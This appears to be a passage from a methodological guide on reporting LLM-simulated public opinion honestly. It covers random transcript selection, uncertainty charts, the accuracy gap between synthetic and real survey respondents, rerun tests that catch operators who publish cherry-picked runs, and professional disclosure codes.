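### Choosing which transcript to print

A transcript helps readers see what the simulated citizens did, but with 8,300 rooms to choose from, the operator could pick a favorable one. The safest rule is to draw the room at random. The operator can do this with the formula that produced the seeds, by replacing the run number with the word "transcript", dividing the resulting hash by 8,300 and using the remainder to select the room. Everything in the formula was public or frozen before the runs, so the operator cannot draw again.

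One random room may still be unrepresentative, and in the running example it has a 45% chance of having ended unanimously. It is better to draw six at random and print each with its final count. The rooms should be printed in full, because an operator who cuts them can choose the best lines. Six rooms with 18 short speeches each come to about 8,000 words, which suits an appendix.

The other honest rule is to show the case closest to the median, on a measure fixed in the plan. This works well for a whole run. For example, the plan might specify the run whose final support is closest to the median of all 100, with the lower run number winning a tie. One run might be the most typical in final support and another in the number of citizens who changed sides, so an operator who chose the measure afterwards could print whichever run read better.

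If most members of a room tend to end up on the same side, reporting a single room with the median outcome can mislead. The median may be three supporters out of six, but few rooms end that way. The operator should draw the room at random instead.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that judges whether online comments are toxic, reports a median verdict, and lets users inspect the simulated jury behind it. The model learned to predict how each person would rate a new comment from 0 to 4, using 107,620 comments that were each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. A moderator specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program then draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

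If five juries have average ratings of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.6, the median is 1.1, but the jury at 3.6 raises the mean to 1.5. The moderator sees a histogram of all the juries next to the verdict and can open one to see each juror's predicted rating. For a yes-or-no verdict, the system can show how the juries split, such as 85% for "toxic" and 15% against.

Gordon and colleagues point out that the median protects against errors about a few jurors but much less against errors that affect most of them. The same is true of simulated citizens. If the model makes nearly every persona too fond of cars, all 100 runs and their median shift together. The jurors in Gordon and colleagues' system never talk to each other, so its distribution only reflects which jurors were drawn.

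The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury's membership that would reverse the verdict. The model report's row on other configurations is based on this idea.

### Displays that readers understand

The obvious chart for 100 results is a histogram, with a bar for each range of support. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* warns that untrained readers often read a bar's height as a value instead of a frequency. Someone might think the tallest bar in the car-ban chart shows the highest support rather than the most common range. An interval drawn as a single line is simpler, but it can make readers focus too much on the range it covers.

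Dot plots avoid some of these problems because readers can count the dots. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) presents one designed for phone screens that shows when a bus will probably arrive. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, so with 20 dots, three dots before 8:05 mean a 15% chance that the bus comes before then. People's estimates of such chances varied about 1.15 times less than with a smooth curve, a modest gain. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment on catching buses, in which dot plots also led to better decisions than descriptions in words. Cumulative curves, which show the chance of arrival by each minute, did nearly as well.

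Another option is to show results one at a time in an animation. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) found that this made people much more accurate at comparing two or three quantities, but made little difference for most questions about a single quantity. An animation would therefore add little to the car-ban headline, but it could help readers see how often support fell between the first survey and the last.

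*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared ways of charting distributions. Participants saw a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player, estimated how often the player would improve the score, and decided whether to pay for him. Dot plots gave the least biased estimates, but other displays led to better decisions. Many participants judged the distance between the two distributions and ignored how wide they were. Marking the average on the chart made decisions slightly worse in most cases, which is a reason to state the average in the text instead.

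Readers can mistake dots that represent runs for simulated citizens. Before a study of the 2022 American midterms, Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, interviewed 13 people about possible charts for election forecasts. Twelve of them thought marks like dots represented real things, such as votes, districts or polls. The researchers therefore printed the meaning of a dot on the chart and used sentences such as "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73". In a chart of the car-ban runs, 100 dots look very much like 100 citizens, 31 of whom support the ban. To make the meaning clear, an operator can write "out of 100 runs, each with 498 simulated citizens, 31 ended with a majority in favour".

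A display can increase trust without improving understanding. Across ten invented presidential elections in *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), participants trusted forecasts most when they were shown as a short text or a dot plot, and less when they were shown as intervals or an animation of falling balls. Since words did worse than dots in the bus experiment, a sentence and a dot plot together are probably the best choice for a public report. The data journalists in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) worried that showing uncertainty would make readers trust them less. The study recommends introducing uncertainty in steps and checking comprehension with a short question inside the article. A council can check comprehension by asking twenty residents what "31 of 100" means before it publishes the report.

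### What weather and election forecasters can do with a distribution

Weather services have worked this way since the early 1990s. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors next week. If the runs stay close together, forecasters can be fairly confident. If some runs show a storm hitting the coast and others show it missing, the average track would be useless, so forecasters describe both possibilities.

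Weather forecasters can also check whether the spread of their runs is right. They collect all the days on which 30% of the runs had rain and count how often it actually rained. Raw ensembles tend to be too narrow, so weather services correct them using past errors. After that correction, forecasters can reasonably report rain in 30% of runs as a 30% chance of rain.

Election forecasters have few events to learn from, but they can check their forecasts against results. Yang, Cai and colleagues used a poll-based model to draw 20,000 possible outcomes for each 2022 governor's race, and their final forecasts picked the winner in 32 of 33 states. In *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur*, Bauer, Klima and colleagues (2021) recommend that the media report the probability of events, such as a coalition winning a majority, instead of party shares alone.

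Applying that advice to a simulated public is risky. The 31 runs with a majority do not mean that the ban has a 31% chance of majority support among residents. Nobody has compared many such counts with what real deliberations decided, so the counts can't be calibrated. Even calibrated probabilities are hard to interpret. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues recall that many people felt misled when Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election after being given a 71% chance on the last day of the campaign, and that people tend to treat likely events as certain. The report's headline should therefore refer to runs and avoid the words "chance" and "probability".

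### Seeds, configurations and real people

A simulated percentage can be wrong about the public for reasons that the spread over seeds does not capture.

| Source of uncertainty | How to measure it | In the car-ban example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Repeat the configuration with new seeds | Average known to within about 0.8 points | More runs |
| Configuration | Run other defensible configurations | Averages from 41% to 56% | Evidence on which configuration is right |
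| Gap between simulated and real people | Ask real people | Unknown | Human answers |

The operator can reduce the first to almost nothing without changing the other two. The gap between simulated and real people is probably the largest of the three.

The best evidence on the size of that gap comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that compared synthetic answers with its own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports an average error of 12 points over nearly 300 questions, with errors above 15 points on about 28% of them. The simulated respondents had unusually detailed personas. Each was the "digital twin" of a real member of Pew's panel, with that person's demographics, voting record and 71 further answers from an earlier survey (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The twin answered one question at a time and had access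 to its previous answers.

Simulation runs can agree closely with one another and still be far from the true value. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), the synthetic estimate of Donald Trump's approval among Americans was 46% in both January and April 2026, while the real figure was 37% in January and 34% in April. These were two different surveys, so the match doesn't test rerunning one simulation with new seeds. But the April sample had 4,981 twins, and if they answer independently, the standard error before weighting is about 0.7 points. The real figure was 12 points away, about 17 times the standard error. A chart of 100 such runs would probably have shown a narrow hump around 46%, with the real figure far outside it.

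Simulated answers sometimes have almost no spread. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 100% of synthetic respondents thought China's influence in the world had been growing, compared with 62% of real ones. It also reports that 98% of synthetic respondents thought China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56 points above the share of real respondents.

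Changing the model changes which questions have large errors. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists questions that only one of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 got right to within 5 points. Both models have since been superseded. A larger sample helps little. In four experiments, Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 and reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models did not help either. A system called THESEUS came within about 2 points of real polls on presidential approval and voting for Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on less familiar questions. A question about closing one city's centre to cars is likely to be unfamiliar.

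The three researchers published their report through Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports more favourable results from a team co-led by someone from Electric Twin, a synthetic-audience company. The team found that synthetic data could reproduce typical answers, and that human survey platforms differed from each other by 10 to 20 points in estimates of voting. Polls of people also miss election results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in 2026, the typical error in the winning margin was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages. The simulation was moderately less accurate there, on a subject where it had plenty of past results and polls to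 draw on.

If the car-ban simulation were as unreliable as Pew's, and its errors followed a bell curve, an average error of 12 points would mean a standard deviation of about 15. Adding the variance from the seeds, whose standard deviation is 0.4 points, raises the total to $\sqrt{15^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 15.005. Running the simulation a hundred times as often would reduce that total by only 0.005 points. The comparison is rough, because Pew's twins answered questionnaires and never deliberated, but nothing suggests that discussion would make the error negligible.

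Human answers are the only way to put a figure on the gap for a particular question. It isn't enough that a simulation matched people on earlier questions, argues Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, because its errors may be larger for some groups or topics than for others. She recommends asking some real people the same question and using their answers to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form, the method (called prediction-powered inference) is

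$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{h} - \bar{s}_{\text{asked}})$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ is the average answer of all the simulated citizens, $\bar{h}$ is the average answer of the people who were asked, and $\bar{s}_{\text{asked}}$ is the average answer of those people's simulated twins.

Suppose 52% of all twins support the ban before any discussion. The council asks 500 residents, chosen at random from those with twins, and finds that 44% support it, compared with 51% of their twins. The correction is therefore minus 7 points, which lowers the estimate from 52% to 45%. This corrects only the first survey. To correct the result after discussion, the council would need to survey residents who had deliberated.

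Hullman reports that in the few studies that have tried such methods on human behaviour, the gain was at most about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. At that rate, 500 residents plus any number of twins would be about as informative as 575 residents.

### When a decision-maker wants one answer

Officials who must approve or reject the ban may object that a page of ranges doesn't help them. Jessica Hullman takes this concern seriously in the case of elections. In *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020), she considers showing readers only intervals or animated outcomes, without a probability of winning. She expects this to make it harder for them to extract a single number, but doubts it would stop them. Readers who work out their own number from a chart may well get it wrong. In *Forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty*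 (2021), she praises The Economist's forecast of the German election, which led with ranges.

The model report gives one answer, "majority against", based on a rule the operator fixed before the runs. Officials can use that line and ignore the rest, but they cannot get a number that someone picked for them from the 100 runs. In the case with two peaks, one number would be false, so the single answer has to be that the outcome varies.

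"Majority against" is a finding about simulated citizens in one configuration. Officials who read it as the opinion of residents are relying on a figure that could be off by 12 points or more, when only 4 points separate 48% from 52%. The headline should therefore say that the citizens are simulated, and the line about comparison with people should be close enough that a journalist who copies one will see the other.

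An official who needs to know what residents think has to ask them, but the 100 runs can still help with preparation. Hullman suggests using language models to explore what could happen and to challenge a researcher's assumptions, a less demanding use than prediction. Before a real deliberation on the car ban, for example, the organisers could read the runs with the highest and lowest support and look for arguments that both official summaries left out. Selecting extreme runs does no harm for this purpose, as long as nobody quotes their percentages.

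## Checking a published simulation for selected runs

A simulated result can reach the public without a full report like the one for the car ban. An auditor, a journalist or the opposing campaign may have only a percentage and a short note on method. They can ask the operator for records and, if they get the whole configuration, rerun the simulation.

### What to ask for

The most useful question to ask the operator is how many complete runs anyone made on this topic before publication, in any version of the simulation. Without the words "in any version", an operator who made 40 runs while adjusting the prompt could answer "one", counting only the final version. It is best to ask in writing, because a false written answer is hard to explain away later.

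| What to ask for | Common gap | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs, including tests | The operator made one run and gives no reason for the number. | The operator won't give a number, or publishes a file named "run 17" without the other 16. |
| Seed rule | Nobody recorded the seed. | The seed is 48213, and nobody can explain where it came from. |
| Exclusions | The report doesn't mention failed runs or unreadable answers. | All the exclusions help the same side. |
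| Configuration history | Early drafts of the prompts have no dates. | The operator changed a prompt after a disappointing run and published the next run. |
| Logs | The log is an ordinary file that anyone could edit. | The provider billed for far more requests than the declared runs needed. |

Gaps in the middle column are too common to be strong evidence of run selection. Tomašević and colleagues found that single runs are the norm, and Siepe and colleagues found that few studies mention failed repetitions. An operator's refusal to supply the missing information is stronger evidence, especially if the operator has the provider's usage records and won't show them.

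Asking for the raw files also guards against fabricated results. In August 2026 an organisation admitted that it had made up polls as a "short-term social experiment". At least one news outlet, some online poll aggregators and a political candidate had already shared them, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026).

A checker can base the request on AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list of twelve items that includes the sponsor, the exact wording of questions, any instructions to chatbots, and how the researchers excluded or replaced data. The checker then only has to add the number of runs, the seed rule, the configuration history and the logs.

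### The rerun test

If the configuration is available, the checker can test a published run directly. They execute $m$ fresh runs with new seeds and count how many are at least as favourable to the operator as the published one. If that count is $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{m+1}$$

Suppose a campaign for the car ban publishes a single run with 56% support, and an auditor runs the same configuration 99 times. Two of the reruns reach 56% or more, so the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

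The formula works because an unselected run is another draw from the same distribution as the reruns. It is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when pooled with the 99 reruns, so it has a 3% chance of being in the top three. The added 1 in the formula counts the published run itself. The test uses only ranks, so the auditor doesn't need to know the standard deviation or assume a bell curve.

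With 99 reruns and the usual 5% threshold, the auditor flags a result if no more than four reruns match it. The chance of catching an operator who published the best of several runs depends on how many runs the operator made.

| Runs the operator chose from | Chance of a flag with 99 reruns | Chance of a flag with 999 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 23% |
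| 10 | 39% | 40% |
| 20 | 61% | 64% |
| 100 | 97% | 99% |

More reruns do little to help detect a selected run. The best of ten runs has only a 40% chance of falling in the top 5% of the distribution, and rerunning the simulation doesn't change that run's position.

For a simulation the size of Shin-Kori, 99 reruns cost about $60 with GPT-6-luna. A journalist with less money could run 19 for about $12. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/20, so the journalist can flag a result only if it beats all 19 reruns. This test catches a result picked as the best of ten runs 34% of the time, and one picked as the best of 100 runs 84% of the time.

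The test is weaker against an operator who stops as soon as a run is good enough. In the running example, 31% of runs show a majority for the ban. An operator who repeats the simulation until a majority appears, then publishes that run, will always get one eventually. The test flags only results in the top 5%, so the chance that it flags the published run is about 5/31, or 16%.

### Rules for the person who checks

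Before the first rerun, the checker should write down which direction counts as favourable, which figure to test, how many reruns to make and which seeds to use. They should then publish every rerun. A campaign that tests 20 honest simulations from its opponents can expect one to fail by chance, and reporting only that one would be the same kind of selection it accuses its opponents of.

A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that the operator cheated. Suppose that out of 1,000 operators, 100 publish the best of ten runs and 900 publish their only run. If each operator is checked with 99 reruns, the test flags about 39 of the 100 and about 45 of the 900, so more than half of the flagged operators are honest. A low p-value is a good reason to ask for the logs, but it isn't enough evidence for a newspaper to print an accusation.

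A flag also does not show how the selection happened. An operator who asks five unrelated questions in one run and publicises the most unusually favourable answer is as likely to fail the test as one who runs a single question five times and publicises the most favourable result.

If the operator published an average of many runs, the auditor should compare it with an average of fresh runs. In the running example, two averages of 100 unselected runs each typically differ by about 0.6 points. If the operator ran each publicly drawn seed ten times and kept the highest result for each seed, a fresh average of 100 runs would be about 3 points lower than the published one, five times the typical difference.

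### Testing a series of reports

An operator who always publishes the best of three runs will usually pass the rerun test on any one report, but an auditor can detect the selection by checking several reports. For each report, the auditor reruns the stated configuration several times and notes whether the published result is above the median of the reruns. A result published without selection is above the median half the time. The best of three runs is below the median only if all three runs are, so it is above the median with probability $1-(1/2)^3$, or 87.5%.

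Over ten reports, the chance that at least nine are above their medians is 64% for the operator who picks the best of three runs and 1% for an honest one. Over 20 reports, the chance that at least 16 are above their medians is 91% for the first operator and 0.6% for the honest one.

These figures assume that the auditor knows each median precisely. With only nine reruns per report, 90 in all, the chance of catching the best-of-three operator over ten reports is still 51%. An auditor with more reruns can improve on counting by calculating the percentage of reruns that each published result beats, then averaging the ten percentages. The average should be about 50% for an honest operator and 75% for the best of three. With the same 1% risk of a false alarm, this method raises the chance of catching the best-of-three operator from 64% to roughly three-quarters.

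Checking the series also exposes an operator who stops at the first run in which a majority supports the client's position. If the simulated public narrowly opposed that position on all ten topics, all ten published results would be above their medians. An honest operator would get that pattern in about one series in a thousand.

The auditor has to choose the reports by a rule that doesn't depend on their results, such as taking every report from one year. They also have to decide which direction was favourable for each report, since a firm may work for both a car lobby and a cycling charity. Even then, a firm that makes only one run for each client can fail the test if it publishes only the results its clients like, because those results will also tend to be on the favourable side of their medians. The auditor should therefore also ask for a list of the firm's unpublished simulations.

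### What published results reveal without reruns

Readers of scientific journals can't repeat most studies for a few dollars, so they look for signs of p-hacking in large collections of published results. P-hacking means trying different analyses or repeating a study until the result is significant. Faridani (2026) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that some forms of it leave no sign.

The proof concerns the t-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. An honest t-statistic is the sum of the true effect, measured in standard errors, and random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that true effects vary from study to study along an identical bell curve, and that every researcher obtains two results and reports the larger. The reported t-statistics then have the distribution of

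$$Z_1 + \max(Z_2, Z_3)$$

where $Z_1$ is the true effect, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are the noise in the two results, and all three are independent draws from the bell curve. Now imagine honest researchers whose true effects are distributed like $\max(Z_2, Z_3)$ and whose noise is $Z_1$. Their t-statistics have exactly the same distribution, so a histogram of published results can't distinguish the two groups. In the first group, however, selection has inflated the results by more than half a standard error on average.

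Faridani extends this to the largest of any number of results. Selection stays hidden if the true effects include an independent component that follows a bell curve and varies at least as much as the noise. The same applies to a firm's archive of simulated percentages. Suppose the configuration averages for different topics follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, while the variation between seeds has a standard deviation of only 4. Without rerunning anything, someone studying the archive could not tell the best of 100 runs from honest results on more popular proposals.

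Other forms of selection do show up in the histogram. When researchers try again only if their first result isn't significant, they create a jump at the threshold. Cai and colleagues describe a similar pattern from "slow" p-hacking, in which researchers nudge a result in small steps until it just crosses the threshold. Caliper tests check for this pattern by comparing the number of results just above the threshold with the number just below. Seed shopping is "fast" in their terms, because each attempt replaces the whole result, and a successful attempt usually overshoots the threshold. In the running example, the first run to show a majority averages 52.6%, so a caliper test may find little crowding just above 50%.

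Even detectable selection takes a lot of data to find. Faridani shows that if true effects vary, a small amount of selection looks almost the same as a small change in those effects. His proposed test measures how far a histogram is from the closest one that honest reporting could have produced. With enough data, it finds every form of selection that is detectable from the histogram.

He applied it to 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals and found distortions in all four research designs he examined. He found none in 17,680 results from 5,310 large medical trials, but that doesn't prove the trials were free of selection. Goldacre and colleagues found misreported trials by comparing papers with their registered plans, a comparison that a histogram can't provide.

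An auditor of a simulation can detect selection more easily than a reader of journals can, because rerunning the simulation shows what honest results would look like for each report separately. If the firm published the best of 100 runs, its archive would not reveal the selection, but 99 reruns of a single report would expose it 97% of the time.

### Innocent reasons for a failed match

The rerun test works only if the auditor runs the same simulation as the operator. With a hosted model, that may no longer be possible a month later. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report by an AAPOR task force, warn that even minor version updates can change a model's output. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, cites a study in the journal Political Analysis in which results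 changed when the researchers repeated the exercise after a model update.

If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the test is impossible. A successor model cannot replace it, since the final results of the six models in the Shin-Kori simulations differed by as much as 18 points.

The description of the configuration may also be incomplete because the operator rents an AI tool and doesn't know exactly how it is configured. Rothschild and colleagues note that companies selling these tools often don't disclose the model version, the settings or the model's standing instructions.

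A hosted model can give different words for the same seed, which rules out comparing transcripts word for word. The rerun test can still be used because it only needs the reruns to vary in the same way as the original, so the auditor should use the same service and settings.

The size of the gap can help separate these causes from selection. Suppose the published figure is 70% and the reruns average 48% with a standard deviation of 4 points. An operator would need about 50 million runs on average to get that result by luck, so a changed model or a missing line in the prompt is far more likely. The auditor can also compare figures that nobody had a reason to select for, such as the average length of a speech or the share of unreadable answers. If those also differ, the model has probably changed.

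An operator can prepare for such a dispute by running a practice question 30 times on the day of the main runs and publishing the results. An auditor can repeat the practice question later. If its average has shifted by several points, a failed match on the main question is weak evidence of selection. Using an open-weight model identified by its hash avoids most of this problem. If a hosted model has changed and the operator kept no records, neither side can settle the dispute.

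### Why reruns don't detect configuration shopping

Suppose the campaign for the car ban tried several prompts, found that reminding each citizen of their first answer raised support from 48% to 54%, and published a run of that version with 54% support. The auditor runs the stated configuration 99 times. About half the reruns reach 54%, so the p-value is about 0.5. The published run is typical of its configuration, so the test does not detect that the campaign chose that configuration for its result.

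The auditor can learn more by changing the configuration, for example by removing the reminder, switching to another model or rewriting the personas. If nearly every change lowers support, the published version is at the favourable end of the range. In the invented set of 24 configurations for the car ban, the highest average was 56%. That configuration's top rank doesn't give a valid p-value of 1/24, because an honest operator doesn't pick a configuration at random and may have had a good reason for choosing that one.

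To find evidence of intent, an auditor needs dated versions of the prompts and the results of any runs made on each. These show whether the operator added the reminder before or after seeing a majority against the ban. Without these records, the auditor can only report how much the result depends on the reminder and leave readers to judge whether it belongs in the prompt.

### What the professional rules require

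AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026 to regulate the use of simulated respondents. Under the *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers must identify AI-generated cases, describe how they generated them, and disclose whether and how humans checked the output. They should not call the result a poll or a survey. According to Key, Aaru's figure first appeared on Axios without a label. A member who released a figure that way would now break the code.

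The code requires a balanced and accurate portrayal of results, and an operator who hides 99 unfavourable runs falls short of that. Members must also discuss any data they excluded or replaced, and an auditor could argue that a discarded run is excluded data. However, the code does not explicitly require members to report the number of runs.

Rothschild and colleagues come closest to asking for the total number of runs. Their report, which AAPOR published in May 2026, divides disclosures into required and "enhanced" ones. The enhanced disclosures are voluntary, though the report urges journals to make them a condition of publication. They include non-default settings that could affect the output, such as a temperature of 0.7, a seed of 42 and three runs. An operator could truthfully report these for the published study and leave out earlier attempts. Operators who can't share the exact prompts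 can also describe them in general terms. That isn't enough for a rerun, because one added line can move the result by 15 points.

The same report advises against disclosing the number of AI "instances", because it depends on technical details such as batching and retries. This is reasonable for single requests or agents, whose number indicates little about quality, but a complete run is much easier to define and count. The report's example statement for synthetic data gives the number of synthetic responses (500) and the date the researchers generated them, and says that no margin of error is possible. It doesn't disclose whether they generated the 500 responses more than once.

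Esomar, a global association of research companies, shares a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. The code requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how much human oversight there was (ICC/Esomar, 2025). When findings are published, researchers and clients must disclose whether synthetic data played a significant role. They must also ensure "no undue selectivity of the findings". "Undue selectivity" describes run selection well, although the code doesn't mention runs.

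The British Polling Council, whose members include most of the well-known British pollsters, had no rule on simulated respondents in its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* as of April 2025. But if a client publishes part of a private poll, and unpublished findings cast doubt on the published ones, the council requires the pollster to release the unpublished findings too. Applied to simulations, this rule would require an operator to release the unfavourable runs.

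The rule probably does not apply to them, however. In *About The BPC*, the British Polling Council limits itself to polls and surveys that set out to measure the opinions of representative samples, and its members agreed in 2024 that focus groups fall outside its remit. According to its *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025), officers wanted to extend full disclosure of related questions to all polls, to stop clients from cherry-picking. Members objected to the requirement itself, partly because it might discourage clients from testing political messages, though one member warned of clients "lying by omission". The president said the rules had failed to keep pace with events, and a member later asked in writing that any redraft consider AI.

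Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) planned to publish a revised code at the end of 2026 and expected it to include its guidance on AI, according to MRS's *Research Policy & Standards Webinar*. The fourth edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, appeared in September 2026. According to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*, the new edition adds material on those three subjects, and independent auditors have certified more than 400 agencies to the standard. A client of a certified agency can ask which clauses of the standard the agency applies to simulated respondents.

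FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages American polls, leaves out simulated ones and explains its decision in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

Professional codes bind the people who sign up to them, and a start-up that sells simulated publics may not belong to any of these bodies. National law may impose further duties. A council can make up for much of the missing coverage in its contract by requiring the operator to disclose every run on the topic and to give an auditor the provider's usage records. Clients of Esomar members already have the right to arrange independent checks on how the researchers collected and prepared the data. An opposing campaign isn't the client, so it can only make what ICC/Esomar call a "reasonable request" for enough technical information to validate the published findings.
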